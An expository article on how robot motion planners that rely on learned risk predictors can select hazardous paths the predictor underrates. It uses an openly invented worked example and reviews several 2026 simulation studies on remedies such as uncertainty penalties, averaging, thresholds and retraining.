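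A robot that refuses too many missions is of little use. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (Iqbal and Kumar, 2026) measured how often planners declined missions for simulated robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each mission offered a direct route over hazards, a mixed route, a long detour over easy ground and the option to decline. A route counted as unsuitable if the robot's measured chance of completing it was below 70%, and every planner was tuned to choose unsuitable routes in at most 5% of missions on average. On a four-legged robot, a policy that learned only which route to prefer declined about 32% of missions. Planners that received a predicted outcome for each route declined 7% to 8%, because they could switch to the detour. On a humanoid robot, the policy declined 57% and the planners with predicted outcomes declined 35% to 36%.

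### When the goal outweighs the risk

Many planners add risk and progress into one score, so they can choose a quick route despite a high predicted risk. Suppose a planner picks the route with the lowest score, where the score is the travel time in seconds plus 20 times the collision risk. It would choose a 10-second route with a 30% risk, which scores 16, over a 20-second detour with a 2% risk, which scores 20.4. If both predictions are correct, better training data would not change the choice, but raising the weight on risk from 20 to 50 would, because the scores would then be 25 and 21.

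Sharma and colleagues chose this kind of score for their camera-guided robots because a strict limit on risk can reject useful movements when predictions are uncertain. Their planner ignores risk below a threshold and penalises the rest, and a network trained on human driving sets the weights for each scene. They kept the collision model fixed while training that network, because training could otherwise have lowered the predicted risk by altering the model instead of finding safer movements.

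The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) uses a penalty and also discards any candidate whose predicted collision risk exceeds a limit. Such a limit works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate, and Serfling and colleagues note that researchers seldom compare these probabilities with the collisions that occur while the robot is driving.

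### An invented example of a missed hazard

The numbers in this example are invented. A planner has 1,000 candidate paths, and its predictor is wrong about only ten of them.

| Type of path | Number | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 200 | 5% | 5% |
| Known hazard | 790 | 90% | 90% |
| Missed hazard | 10 | 1% | 90% |

The ten paths with missed hazards have the lowest predicted risk scores, so a planner that takes the lowest-scoring path always meets a missed hazard, while a robot that chose a path at random would meet one 1% of the time.

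The size of the problem can be expressed as a gap:

gap = true risk − predicted risk

The predictor underestimates the average risk of a random path by only 0.9 percentage points (72.1% predicted, 73.0% true), but it underestimates the risk of the chosen path by 89 points (1% predicted, 90% true). A developer who tested it on random paths would conclude that it was almost perfect. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a model's average error puts no limit on its error for the plan that the planner picks.

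The planner's choice in this example depends on the order of the scores. If the missed hazards had scored 6% instead of 1%, the planner would have chosen a safe path every time, even though the predictor would still have been badly wrong about the hazards. When the predictor gives a safe path a high score instead, the result is usually no worse than a detour.

The more candidate paths a planner considers, the more likely it is to find a hazardous one that the predictor rates as safe. If 1% of all possible paths are of this kind, ten random candidates include at least one about 10% of the time, a hundred do 63% of the time, and 1,000 almost always do.

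Small random errors can also mislead a planner, because the best of many noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for candidates that are about equally good in reality. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best-scoring of N candidates looks better than it is by roughly σ√(2 ln N). With a σ of 5 points, that is about 15 points for 100 candidates and 19 for 1,000.

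### What the usual remedies would change

Suppose the planner adds 20 points to the score of any path that a detector flags as unfamiliar, and the detector catches eight of the ten missed hazards. Those eight now score 21% and rank below the safe paths. The other two still score 1%, so the planner picks one of them and the gap is still 89 points. If the detector had an independent 80% chance of catching each missed hazard, it would catch all ten only about 11% of the time. To catch all ten 90% of the time, it would need a 99% chance for each. An ensemble-based penalty fails in the same way if no member predicts the danger, and in RACER's simulated rollover only one member did.

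Averaging over candidates, as MPPI does, changes the result more. The table shows each path type's share of the total weight if the cost is the predicted risk in percentage points. The temperature sets how strongly the weighting favors the lowest-cost paths.

| Temperature | Missed hazards | Safe paths | Known hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 10 | 7% | 93% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2% | 36% | 62% |

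At a temperature of 10, the 200 safe paths far outweigh the ten missed hazards. The uncertainty penalty also helps at this temperature, cutting the missed hazards' share of the weight from 7% to about 2%. At 100, the known hazards dominate the average because there are so many of them. At any temperature, the averaged path is a new one that the predictor has not scored.

Rejecting every path with a predicted risk above 10% would remove all 790 known hazards but none of the missed ones. If the planner then chose at random from the remaining 210 paths, it would pick a missed hazard 4.8% of the time. If it chose the path with the lowest predicted risk, it would still always pick one. No threshold on predicted risk can remove the missed hazards and keep the safe paths, because the missed hazards have lower predicted risk than the safe paths. A threshold on familiarity, which raised EVORA's success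 rate in simulation, can separate them if the hazards look unfamiliar.

Developers can at least set a threshold using the planner's own choices. Iqbal and Kumar ran each planner on 100 simulated robots kept out of training and recorded how often it selected an unsuitable route at each threshold. For each robot, they counted the worst error rate at that threshold or any stricter one. They then used the least strict threshold that satisfied

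(sum of the 100 error rates + 1) / 101 ≤ target

For a target of 5%, the average error rate can be at most 4.05%. In the invented example, a planner that picks the path with the lowest score would exceed this limit at every threshold that allows any path, so it would decline every mission. The method limits the average error only for robots and missions like those used to set the threshold. Iqbal and Kumar say the guarantee doesn't extend to robots with damage beyond the range found in those robots.

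Retraining on the planner's own drives corrects the errors that the planner finds. In the example, the robot hits a missed hazard on its first drive, and the collision becomes a training label. If the ten paths cross unrelated hazards and each crash corrects the prediction for one path, correcting all ten takes ten drives. Driving at random, the robot would take about 2,900 drives on average to meet all ten hazards. If all ten paths cross the same log, one crash may be enough. Gandhi and colleagues' drone and DevGRU both learned from collisions of this kind. However, the robot has to survive the crashes, and retraining can't help where a hazard looks just like safe ground, as the leaf-covered rocks in WayFASTER did.

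### Evidence from simulated planners

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether longer planning makes plans worse. Their planners used world models to predict what a camera would show after a series of actions. In one task, a simulated agent had to go through a door between two rooms. The planner drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, drew 300 more like them, and repeated this for 30 rounds.

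Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. In all 61 cases where they could compare the two plans, the failed final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one.

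They traced the problem to incorrect training labels. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated the effect of the agent's actions, and the final plans contained actions that were too large. The table shows how well several remedies worked.

| Method | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard planner | 39% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
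| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement in an ensemble of five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected labels | 82% |

As in the invented example, the ensemble penalty caught some bad plans but missed many others. The round-trip check uses a small network to infer the total of the actions between two successive predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions don't match it. Averaging did not prevent bad plans, since MPPI's averaged plan failed on 75 of the 111 problems it had solved at some point.

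The problem was serious in only seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In those seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved earlier, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Planning again during the drive helped. The standard planner succeeded on 88% of the door problems when its searches ran for only ten rounds and it could plan a second time.

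For each simulated robot-arm task, Jia and colleagues gave a model 30 action sequences taken from demonstrations. In 95% of tasks, at least one sequence worked. The sequence with the lowest predicted cost worked in 50% of tasks with one model and 52% with another, compared with 45% for a random sequence. In a simulated kitchen, the model's choice worked in 52% of tasks and a random one in 56%. Choosing by predicted cost therefore did about as well as choosing at random, whereas in the invented example it does clearly worse.

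The arm results looked more like the example when the planner searched freely. Quadrupling the search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

Jia and colleagues found a different problem on a version of the door task. In 19 of 25 failures, the model rated a working path through the door above the planner's best final candidate, so the planner had missed a higher-rated path. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' result, because a planner can choose an overrated plan and still miss a good one that the model rates even higher. In a block-pushing task, the type of failure depended on the model's quality. When Jia and colleagues stored one model's numbers less precisely, the share of failures in which it ranked a bad plan above a working one rose from 22% to 80%.

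In a similar block-pushing task, *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) reports that the chosen plans were predicted to make an average of 10.9 pixels of progress but made 1.2. The training data already included extra examples, made by slightly changing the actions in human demonstrations and simulating the results. In a separate test with shared candidate plans, this more varied data cut the difference between the true and predicted cost of the chosen plan from 5.93 to 2.27. The study did not test retraining on the planner's own runs.

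Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ranked the 300 candidates left in a planner's final round by predicted cost, and then by the same cost applied to the real outcome. Depending on the task, an average of 2.6 to 4.1 candidates were in the top 30 of both rankings, compared with the three expected by chance. Once the planner had discarded everything that looked bad, the model's scores were little help in identifying the best of the remaining candidates.

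Some optimism can come from the model's training rather than the planner's search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that, on a simulated goal-reaching task, several planners' predicted results exceeded their actual results by nearly the same amount. The paper attributes this to a training method that biases the model's estimates upward. If the search were the main cause, the gap would probably have differed more between planners.

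An uncertainty penalty can also lead a robot to choose worse paths. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot driving among fixed and moving obstacles. Without a penalty, 26% of runs ended in a collision. A strong penalty for ensemble disagreement raised this to 34%, while a penalty of the same weight from a collision predictor trained on past crashes lowered it to 14%. With 200 runs for each setting, the rise could partly be chance, but the disagreement penalty clearly did not reduce collisions as intended. The ensemble's predictions differed most where the robot's movements were hard to predict, which had little relation to where it was likely to crash. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) had already found that planners using learned models often predicted more reward than they obtained, and that ensembles were not enough to prevent this.

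### What the field failures show

BADGR's crashes in a new area and WayFASTER's collisions with trees are evidence of missing training data. They don't show that the planner's search made the predictor's errors worse, because neither team drove random candidate paths from the same starting points to compare the prediction errors. Many random paths towards the goal would also hit a tree on the direct route. The trials of Cai and colleagues' EVORA and of TravSUITE also lacked this comparison.

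With the invented numbers, a robot running such a test outdoors would hit dozens of known hazards in 100 random drives but meet only about one missed hazard. Sharma and colleagues' lidar labels also cover paths that the robot never drove, so a developer could use them to compare the gap on chosen and random paths without driving the random ones, at least for obstacles that lidar can measure.

Some planners err towards caution instead. Serfling and colleagues cite several studies in which planners limited the predicted probability of a collision and the robots collided much less often than the limit allowed. Those planners mostly calculated the risk from estimates of where obstacles would move, so the results may not apply to predictors that learn from a robot's own crashes.

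### When the robot leaves the path that the predictor judged

A robot can crash even when its planned path is safe, because it doesn't follow the path exactly. Suppose a path passes 50 cm from a ditch and the wheels slip 70 cm downhill. A predictor that scored only the ground along the path would be right about that ground, but the robot would still end up in the ditch.

Mundane and colleagues' system, EGT, predicts where the vehicle will actually go. They had a simulated Husky attempt 8,808 paths on seven terrains, while a controller corrected its steering along the way. A network learned to predict the resulting movements, including the controller's corrections. For each new path, it generates 30 possible drives. A drive counts as successful if it stays within 1 m of the path and ends at least 80% of the way along it:

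chance of completing the path = successful drives / 30

The planner accepts a path if 27 of its 30 drives succeed (a 90% chance) and normally rejects it if only 21 do (70%). It compares 100 paths this way, then chooses among the accepted ones by distance to the goal and by how badly the worst tenth of the drives went. If the planner uses too few drives for each path, a few lucky ones can hide a danger. *RAP* (2022), which describes a planner that predicts people's movements, found that a conventional planner underestimated collision risk when it used fewer than 16 predictions.

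On 650 paths over unfamiliar simulated terrain, EGT wrongly rejected 13 of the 598 paths that the vehicle could complete and wrongly accepted four of the 52 that it couldn't. A rule that limited the vehicle's tilt to 45 degrees wrongly accepted seven of the 52 and rejected more than a third of the 598.

Mundane and colleagues then compared complete navigation systems, with 50 simulated trials per terrain. GP-navigation needs no prior training and maps slopes and their uncertainty as it drives. TAL learned from the same simulated drives as EGT but predicts the vehicle's movement one step at a time. The table shows how often the vehicle got stuck or tipped over.

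| Terrain | EGT | GP-navigation | TAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 40% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 46% | 48% |
| 3 | 2% | 26% | 46% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from predicting the vehicle's actual movements, because the three systems also used different rules to choose their paths. Mundane and colleagues did not report how many of the other two systems' failures began when the vehicle left its planned path.

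EGT's planner could still choose paths that its predictor wrongly accepts. In the 650-path test, only four of the 589 paths that EGT accepted failed (0.7%). But the planner had not picked those paths as the best of 100 candidates, so the failure rate for chosen paths could be higher. The trials on a real Jackal were demonstrations without a measured failure rate, and the robot had to stop for about a second to plan each move. EGT also assumes firm ground, so it would not predict that a vehicle will sink into mud.
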